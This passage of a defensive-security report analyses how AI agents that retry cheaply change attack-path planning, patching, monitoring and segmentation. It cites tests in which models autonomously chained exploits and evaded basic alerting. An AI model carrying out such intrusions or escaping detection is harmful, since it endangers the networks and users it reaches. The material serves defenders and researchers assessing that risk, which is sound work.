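Once there are several paths, cutting the success rate of different steps by the same proportion no longer has the same effect. The table shows what happens in the earlier example with three entries if the defenders halve the success rate of one step.

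| Step halved | Attacker's chance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Shared step S | 18.6% | 50% |
| Entry A | 31.6% | 15% |
| Entry B | 35.8% | 4% |
| Entry C | 36.6% | 2% |

S still behaves like a step in a single chain because every path passes through it. The entries can partly replace one another, so a cut at one of them has a smaller effect.

These values also change as defenders make repairs. Removing B from the original network lowers the attacker's chance of success by only 3 percentage points. If the defenders have already removed A, removing B lowers it by 14 points, from 26% to 12%. A list that ranks each step separately would put B near the bottom in both cases. Defenders who plan to block several parallel routes need to evaluate the fixes together.

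### When the attacker responds

Attackers can change their plans after they see where the defenses are. Suppose an attacker can try only one of two routes, which work 60% and 50% of the time, and the defenders can take a total of 30 percentage points off the two success rates. If the defenders take all 30 points off the better route, it works only 30% of the time, but the attacker can switch to the other and succeed 50% of the time. If they take 20 points off the first and 10 off the second, both routes work 40% of the time and the attacker gains nothing by switching.

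Real attackers can also switch routes during an attack. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) models an attacker who tries to get past one security control, sees whether the attempt worked, and can then continue or move to another. Each failure can make the next try less likely to work, and after a set number of failures the control locks the attacker out. The defenders divide a fixed amount of delay among the controls. The attacker's score falls as the attack takes longer, and this reduction can also represent a constant risk of detection.

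Planning for every possible series of successes and failures would take far too long. Tan and colleagues prove that the attacker needs only one number for each available control, which measures how good the other options would have to be for the attacker to skip that control. The attacker's best plan is always to try the control with the highest number. On the paper's test networks, the new method calculated these numbers in under 15 seconds, while a standard method failed to finish any of them in 15 minutes.

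The method also calculates how much a small increase in delay at each control would lower the attacker's score, after accounting for the attacker's response. Defenders can use these sensitivities to shift delay toward the controls where it lowers the score most, then recalculate and repeat.

One of the paper's examples shows the effect of treating connected paths as separate. The attacker can take a slow route that takes 2.5 units of time and always works unless the attacker is detected. The alternative starts with an equally reliable step that takes one unit and opens 20 further options, each of which takes a tenth of a unit and works 10% of the time. If detections occur at a constant average rate of one per unit of time, the slow route succeeds 8% of the time.

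An attacker who treated the 20 options as 20 separate chains would count the opening step 20 times and always choose the slow route. The best plan completes the opening step once and succeeds 18% of the time. Defenders who made the same mistake would protect the wrong route and underestimate their risk by more than half.

The model assumes that the attacker knows every success rate and delay, so it describes a worst case. It can efficiently represent only attacks in which each part of the graph consists of steps in sequence or of alternatives. If the attacker has to complete several branches in any order, finding the best plan becomes NP-hard. The tests used artificial networks and two small published attack models, and mainly measured how fast the calculations ran.

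### Where AI removes a bottleneck

Google DeepMind's researchers start from the attacker's costs instead of the shape of the network. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger is that AI could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. Their framework has four stages:

1. Choose a set of representative attacks. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.
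2. Find the bottlenecks, the phases that take the most time, money or skill.
3. Design tests of whether an AI model can do the work in those phases.
4. Run the tests and estimate how much the model would lower the cost of each attack.

To check their bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what a typical Google security expert working without AI would need to repeat 13 major historical attacks. The researchers called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

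| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

With so few attacks, one unusual case can change the averages. Without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, the share for actions on objectives falls from 18% to 11%, and the average cost of that stage falls from $525,000 to $16,500. Only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack, although a second reviewer checked every estimate.

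The bottleneck in an attack can differ from the step that a cut set identifies. Suppose an attack takes 100 days of work, with 60 spent on writing exploits and 10 on each of four other steps. An AI system that saves 90% of the exploit work reduces the total to 46 days, while one that saves 90% of the work on another step reduces it only to 91, so exploit writing is the bottleneck to watch. But if one of the 10-day steps is the only way to reach the database, removing that step stops every attack on the database, however little work the exploits take.

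The two answers are also useful to different people. Attackers do much of their weaponization on their own computers, where the target company can't interrupt them. An AI developer can hinder that work by training its models to refuse it or by filtering requests. Rodriguez and colleagues describe using their results to choose such safeguards. A company protecting its own network usually has more use for a cut set.

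Bottlenecks move as AI improves. In the example, exploit writing falls from 60% of the work to 13%, and each of the other steps rises from 10% to 22%. Measured strengths can change quickly too. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025, it succeeded at 40% of tasks on avoiding detection and attribution but 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. In Irregular's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra completed every short exploitation task and about half of those on avoiding detection. The tests were different, but a defense plan based on the 2025 results would now have its priorities in the wrong order.

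A cut set doesn't change when a known step becomes easier or more reliable, but it fails if AI opens a route missing from the graph.

### Attack paths and lists of flaws

Companies call the routine use of these methods attack path management. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon designed an early system, Microsoft's Heat-ray, to stop attackers from using the accounts on one computer to take over others (*Heat-ray*). According to Ngo, Heat-ray suggested permissions to remove and learned from administrators' answers which changes they would accept.

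In the usual process today, software scans the network and builds the graph, analysts choose the most important problems, administrators fix them, and regular scans look for new ones. The regular scans are necessary because everyday work keeps creating paths. Ngo cites Atkinson's 2025 finding that about 70% of users in the surveyed networks had at least one path to Tier 0.

BloodHound Enterprise, a product of the security company SpecterOps, looks for choke points, which are edges that many accounts could use on the way to critical systems (Tier 0). SpecterOps says one view groups the problems by category and shows how many accounts and other identities each one exposes. According to Ngo's description of the company's patent, an edge's score is the number of nodes that could reach Tier 0 through it.

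Removing an edge with a high score may not protect anyone. Suppose 1,000 accounts can reach a group that has two separate permissions over Tier 0. Each permission scores about 1,000, but removing only one leaves all 1,000 accounts with a path to Tier 0. An administrator would have to remove both. A method based on cut sets would identify the pair directly.

Most of the published evidence of benefits comes from the vendor. SpecterOps says in *See Your Enterprise Like an Attacker* that customers reduce their risk by an average of 35% in the first 30 days and that fixing one choke point cuts more than 17,000 paths. It also describes an organization that cut its findings by 85% in a month. These figures measure paths and problems in the graph, not intrusions. Path counts are especially hard to interpret because they multiply quickly. A route with 14 stages and two options at each has 16,384 paths,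 so cutting 17,000 could end the attacker's access or leave many other paths open.

Many security teams instead rank flaws one at a time. The table compares three common sources for such rankings with path analysis.

| Source | What it shows | Does it use a map of the network? |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe a flaw is | No |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | The estimated chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days | No |
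| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA | Flaws that attackers are known to have exploited | No |
| Attack path analysis | Which steps lead to critical systems | Yes |

A severe and widely exploited flaw can rank high on the first three even if it is on an isolated test machine. An unnecessary permission that gives every employee a path to Tier 0 appears on none of them, because it isn't a software flaw. Zhang and colleagues rank whole paths for the same reason. But blocking the most probable path doesn't stop the attacker if defenders block it at the wrong step. In the earlier example, that path runs through A and S. Blocking it at S leaves the attacker no chance of success, but blocking it at A leaves a 26% chance.

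An analyst can't use an EPSS score as a step's success rate, because the score doesn't measure how often an attempt works. EPSS also learns from past exploitation, so its scores could be too low if AI agents begin to try a wider range of flaws.

Lists of flaws still have an important advantage because a company can use them without an accurate map. They also suit the first step of an intrusion, where the NCSC found AI-assisted attackers exploiting known weaknesses in late 2026. A company that has found a shared step like S may need months to redesign the permissions behind it. In the meantime, CISA's catalog can help it decide which entries to close first.

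## Which defenses hold against attackers that retry cheaply

Defenders can use a cut set to decide where to break a chain, but they also have to choose how. They can fix the flaw that makes a step possible, add a step, limit the number of attempts, or reduce what the attacker gains from a completed attack. Some defenses that worked well against people may work poorly against AI agents, which can try again for a few dollars.

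### Friction and firm barriers

Many protections work by making an attack tedious. A forgotten server may sit on the internet for years without trouble because no skilled attacker has thought it worth looking for. *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes a 2026 argument by Anthropic's researchers, who expect such protections to fail against a machine that never gets tired or bored. They expect barriers that block an attack outright to hold.

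If each try costs c and works with probability q, an attacker spends c ÷ q per success on average. The table uses invented costs of $500 a try for a skilled person and $5 for an agent.

| Chance that a try works | Average cost per success, person | Average cost per success, agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,000 | $50 |
| 1% | $50,000 | $500 |
| 0.1% | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| 0% | No success | No success |

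Suppose a successful attack is worth $10,000 to the attacker. A defense that cuts an attempt's chance of success to 1% makes the attack unprofitable for a person, but an agent would still make money at 0.1%. Only the firm barrier in the last row stops both.

The table leaves out the risk of detection. Because of that risk, friction keeps more of its value on a victim's network than on the attacker's own computers.

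Delay can also help if defenders use the extra time. In OpenAI's browser test, GPT-6 Astra needed 12 more hours to deal with protections the first build lacked. Suppose an agent can build an exploit 20 hours after a patch comes out, and most users install the patch within 24 hours. Protections that add 12 hours would delay the exploit to 32 hours, after most users had installed the patch. If users took two weeks to install it, the extra 12 hours would hardly matter.

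A barrier that is firm by design can also fail in practice, because one configuration mistake can leave a gap that an agent will find if it keeps trying. AISI discovered this when it tested its own systems.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of a staging copy of the institute's research platform. The testers assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted data that researchers should not be able to read. One model found a five-step path to other users' data for under £150 in tokens. The path required no action from the victims. AISI's engineers, who have since fixed the problem, thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

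The project used less than £1,000 of tokens, plus time from AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams. AISI does not report how many attempts failed or how many of the models found the path, so the exercise shows that an agent can find a five-step chain in a real system, but not how often it would.

Having a coding agent read only the source code was the easiest method to start, but it took the most human time. It produced the most reports of serious flaws, and experienced engineers had to sort through them. Many of the flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit in practice. AISI got clearer results by letting an agent probe the running system, or by having a security researcher direct the model and approve each action. Both methods found the configuration mistake behind the five-step path.

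Many of the flaws AI finds may be of little use to an attacker. Sophos, a security company that sells protection against exploits, reports that Mozilla credited Claude Mythos Preview with only three numbered vulnerabilities in Firefox and classified the other 268 findings as hardening, extra layers of defense, or bugs in code that nobody could exploit. By that count, about 1% of the findings were serious on their own. The rest may still matter in chains. Sophos also cites a report from Palo Alto Networks, another security company, that Mythos can combine several less severe flaws into a critical exploit.

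How much a fix helps depends on how many similar flaws remain. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that would each work for some link in a chain, and its maker finds and fixes 300 of them at random. An attacker who already has a working chain of three flaws has a 34% chance that all three survive (0.7³). But an attacker who starts a new search still has 700 flaws to find. If only three flaws would work for a required step, fixing all three would block that step.

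### Installing fixes faster

A patch protects only those who install it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and warned that the model could turn public information about a patched flaw into a working exploit without human help. Skilled researchers had typically needed days to weeks to do this for each flaw. Anthropic advised organizations to turn on automatic updates where possible and to give urgent attention to security fixes in the components they use.

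According to Adkins's *How quickly should you install security updates?*, the UK's Cyber Essentials certification scheme gives organizations 14 days to install fixes for serious vulnerabilities. If attackers need ten days to build an exploit after a patch comes out, a company that patches on day 14 is exposed for four days. If AI cuts the ten days to one, the same company is exposed for 13 days and would have to patch within a day to avoid exposure.

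Patching this quickly is hard when there are so many fixes. Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, cites a report that Microsoft patched more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, and sees this as a benefit to the company's customers. The NCSC had already told organizations, in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), to expect many patches for problems that had built up over decades.

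Updates can also cause disruption. Whitehouse quotes a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that faster patching could create problems if firms can't test changes and recover from failures safely. If one fix in 500 disrupted an important system, a company that needed half of Microsoft's 1,400 fixes would face one or two disruptions that month.

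Fast patching doesn't protect against flaws that only the attacker knows about. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, argues that earlier waves of attacks ended when the underlying technology changed, and that patching harder is not usually the long-term answer. It gives the example of payment card data stolen from shops. Chip cards made stolen data harder to use in person, and encryption meant the shops' systems held less data worth stealing.

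### Removing whole classes of flaw

Memory-safe programming languages are one such change. They prevent a common kind of bug in which a program reads or changes memory it should not. According to Sophos, both Anthropic and OpenAI recommend moving critical code to these languages and using protections that block whole classes of exploit. Sophos sells such protections, so it has a commercial interest in the recommendation.

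Charrier and colleagues found that memory corruption accounted for roughly 35% of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025. A chain needs several flaws, so eliminating memory corruption flaws could break more than 35% of chains. If each flaw in a three-flaw chain had an independent 35% chance of being a memory flaw, 73% of such chains would contain at least one (1 − 0.65³). The real share is probably higher for attacks on browsers and kernels, where memory flaws are common, and lower for attacks on business appliances, where attackers often exploit design mistakes. An attacker might also replace the missing memory flaw with another kind of flaw.

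Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, and a computer can check the proof. This used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

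If a proof rules out failure for every input in a given range, an attacker can't cause one by retrying within that range. Random testing gives a weaker guarantee, because even if a million inputs cause no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten million random inputs might find 30 that worked.

The proofs cover only 239 test programs, or about two per library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program would finish without a crash or memory error on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of a particular type of processor and operating system. An application that uses the same library differently may have no such guarantee.

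A program can also be insecure without crashing, for example by showing one customer's records to another. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It tests four ways of using AI models to find them, and the simplest worked best. To prove that a program has no such bugs, someone would first have to state precisely who should be able to see what.

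### What hardening has done to browser attacks

Sandboxes and similar protections add steps to an exploit chain. Detected browser attacks have fallen, which is some evidence that these protections work outside tests, but Charrier and colleagues caution that attackers may also have become better at hiding.

Detected zero-days in operating systems rose from 31 to 39 in a year, and those in business products rose from 36 to 43, so better hiding is probably not the whole explanation for the fall in browser detections. It could still explain much of the fall if hiding improved most among attackers who target browsers, such as surveillance vendors. Charrier and colleagues think the vendors' growing secrecy makes discovery harder.

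Some of the rise in operating system flaws may come from browser attacks. All the sandbox escapes that investigators identified in 2025 exploited the operating system or hardware, so one browser attack could add more flaws to the operating system count than to the browser count. Each attack would still need a browser flaw, so the browser count is the better guide to how many of these attacks investigators saw, except for those that began with an n-day.

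Hardening browsers does not seem to have reduced attackers' overall use of zero-days, which stayed between 60 and 100 a year. Attackers appear to have moved to other targets. Just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 involved security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network.

For a company, such a shift can cancel the benefit. Suppose attackers have a 30% chance of getting in through a browser and, independently, a 40% chance through a network appliance, which gives them a 58% chance overall. Better browser protection cuts the first chance to 10% and the overall chance to 46%. If attackers then put more effort into appliances and raise the second chance to 55%, the overall chance rises to about 60%.

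### Monitoring and response

Monitoring can end an attack after a failed try, but only if somebody, or some automated system, responds to the alert in time.

Published tests provide little evidence of how often defenders catch a failed try. AISI's cyber ranges have had no security team watching or responding. Its cloud exercise was a closer test, since the staging copy had the same detection systems as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while AISI's more advanced monitoring identified some of the agent's aggressive behavior as unusual. AISI does not report what share of the activity this monitoring flagged, or whether a response could have stopped the agent before it reached other users' data. A forecaster therefore can't use the exercise to estimate the chance of detection.

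The speed of the response also matters. Suppose monitoring raises an alert two hours into an attack and a person acts on it 12 hours later, 14 hours after the attack began. On AISI's Zero Energy range, that would stop a typical GPT-6 Astra run, which took 42.6 hours, well before it finished. It would stop a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run, which took 15.4 hours, only shortly before the end. That model's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, would already have finished. Hugging Face's defenders also responded too late to stop the agents from spreading.

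The number of attacks is also a problem. The agents behind the recent attacks in the UK are noisy and easy to detect, but Whitehouse warns that organizations without strong operational discipline risk being overwhelmed. If a security team can check 50 alerts a day and agents trigger 500, the team will miss nine in ten unless it can sort them well. Anthropic recommends using AI models for much of this work, including sorting alerts, summarizing events and deciding what a person needs to look at.

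Routers and security appliances are also hard to monitor. In October, after further attacks on products that give employees remote access to company networks, Whitehouse urged all vendors of such equipment to adopt the NCSC's guidance on monitoring and forensic features. In a post Whitehouse quotes, the NCSC tells company boards that monitoring can't detect every threat. It recommends threat hunting, in which analysts look for intruders without waiting for an alert.

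### Limiting what an attacker gains

Other defenses limit the damage after an exploit succeeds. Segmentation divides a network into sections with few connections between them, and least privilege gives each account only the access it needs. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* recommends segmentation for this purpose, along with egress filtering, which restricts what machines can send out of the network. New Zealand's NCSC also advises organizations to be able to detect and contain malicious activity across the whole network.

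Expel, a security company, argues that these measures obstruct human and AI attackers alike. It cites the Cloud Security Alliance's finding that egress filtering blocked every public exploit for a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library. This is good evidence that a firm barrier can stop many different exploits, but it comes from a single incident and covers only public exploits.

How much segmentation helps depends on how often attackers can cross from one section to another. Suppose a company divides its data equally among ten sections and an attacker gets into one. If the attacker has a 10% chance of reaching each of the other nine, the average loss is 1.9 sections. If an AI agent raises that chance to 90%, the average loss is 9.1 sections, almost as bad as having no segmentation. If one shared weakness opens either all nine sections or none, the average loss is the same, but the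 company is much more likely to lose everything.

The two Astra models took over the research section of the Zero Energy network in every completed run, which is a warning about segmentation. The configuration error on that range makes it unclear how well the test measured segmentation, but real networks have such errors too. AISI's cloud platform had one in the isolation between its users. Regularly checking that the boundaries work may therefore be as important as having them.

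### The NCSC's advice

In its posts of November and December 2026, the NCSC recommended mostly familiar measures. It said in November that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and that good standard practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. In the same post, which Martin quotes, the agency said that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

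KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) describes the December advice, which followed the Zero Energy results. The table shows how each of the main recommendations affects an attack.

| Recommendation | Effect on the attacker's chain |
|---|---|
| Take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there | Removes a route |
| Put many of the others behind identity checks or a company VPN (a private connection) | Adds a step |
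| Patch internet-facing systems within hours | Removes known flaws sooner |
| Replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that staff can't scan, patch or monitor | Removes a route |
| Use passkeys, or multi-factor authentication where passkeys aren't possible | Makes stolen passwords less useful |
| Monitor continuously and be ready to isolate systems | Limits retries |
| Keep tested backups | Reduces the damage |

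The advice to remove systems from the internet fits Anthropic's argument best. An agent can't reach such a system over the internet no matter how many times it retries, and the defender doesn't need to know which flaws the system has. A VPN is less certain protection because attackers can target the VPN software itself, so it must be patched as quickly as the systems behind it.

The NCSC considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. Defenders could probably detect such attacks. The agency does not claim that AI can now reliably break into any well-defended organization. It expects openly downloadable models to reach capability comparable to the latest models during 2027, and it tells organizations that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

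### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least for now. Martin (2026) summarizes the reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and can usually try again if it doesn't. A defender often gets no clear signal, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an intruder nobody has noticed.

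Defenders also work on systems that people are using. A bad patch or firewall rule can cause the same disruption as an attack, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarizing threat reports, and judging others by factors like how many systems they affect and how easily staff could reverse them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, similarly argues that attackers have stronger incentives to automate than defenders and face fewer barriers.

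Others are more optimistic about defense. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes work with the NCSC on how AI could harden systems, improve detection, and automate the response to attacks. It argues that organizations that prepare now can keep an advantage over attackers. Anthropic expects defenders to come out ahead in the long run, after a difficult transition. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that will look for and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. But Chismon says nobody has yet made autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy.

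Defenders may also benefit from knowing their own systems. Aikido, a security company, compared 1,000 AI-run security tests and found seven times as many serious issues when the AI could read the source code as when it had limited access to the code. This was not a controlled experiment, and the companies that shared their code may have differed from the others. Attackers can also read open-source code, and they sometimes steal closed-source code. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 espionage campaign that targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code, which could help the attackers find new zero-days.

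Chismon's argument is most convincing for companies that run networks. It applies less to software makers, who can look for flaws and test fixes on copies that nobody depends on. They also get clearer feedback, since a test shows whether an exploit still works after a fix and a computer can check a proof. AISI's exercise falls between the two. A staging copy let agents probe the system without disrupting anyone, but experienced engineers still had to decide which findings mattered.

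If this is right, AI will first help the people who write software, and everyone else will benefit only as fast as they install the fixes. Attackers can exploit the delay, as they did in the late-2026 attacks on known weaknesses.
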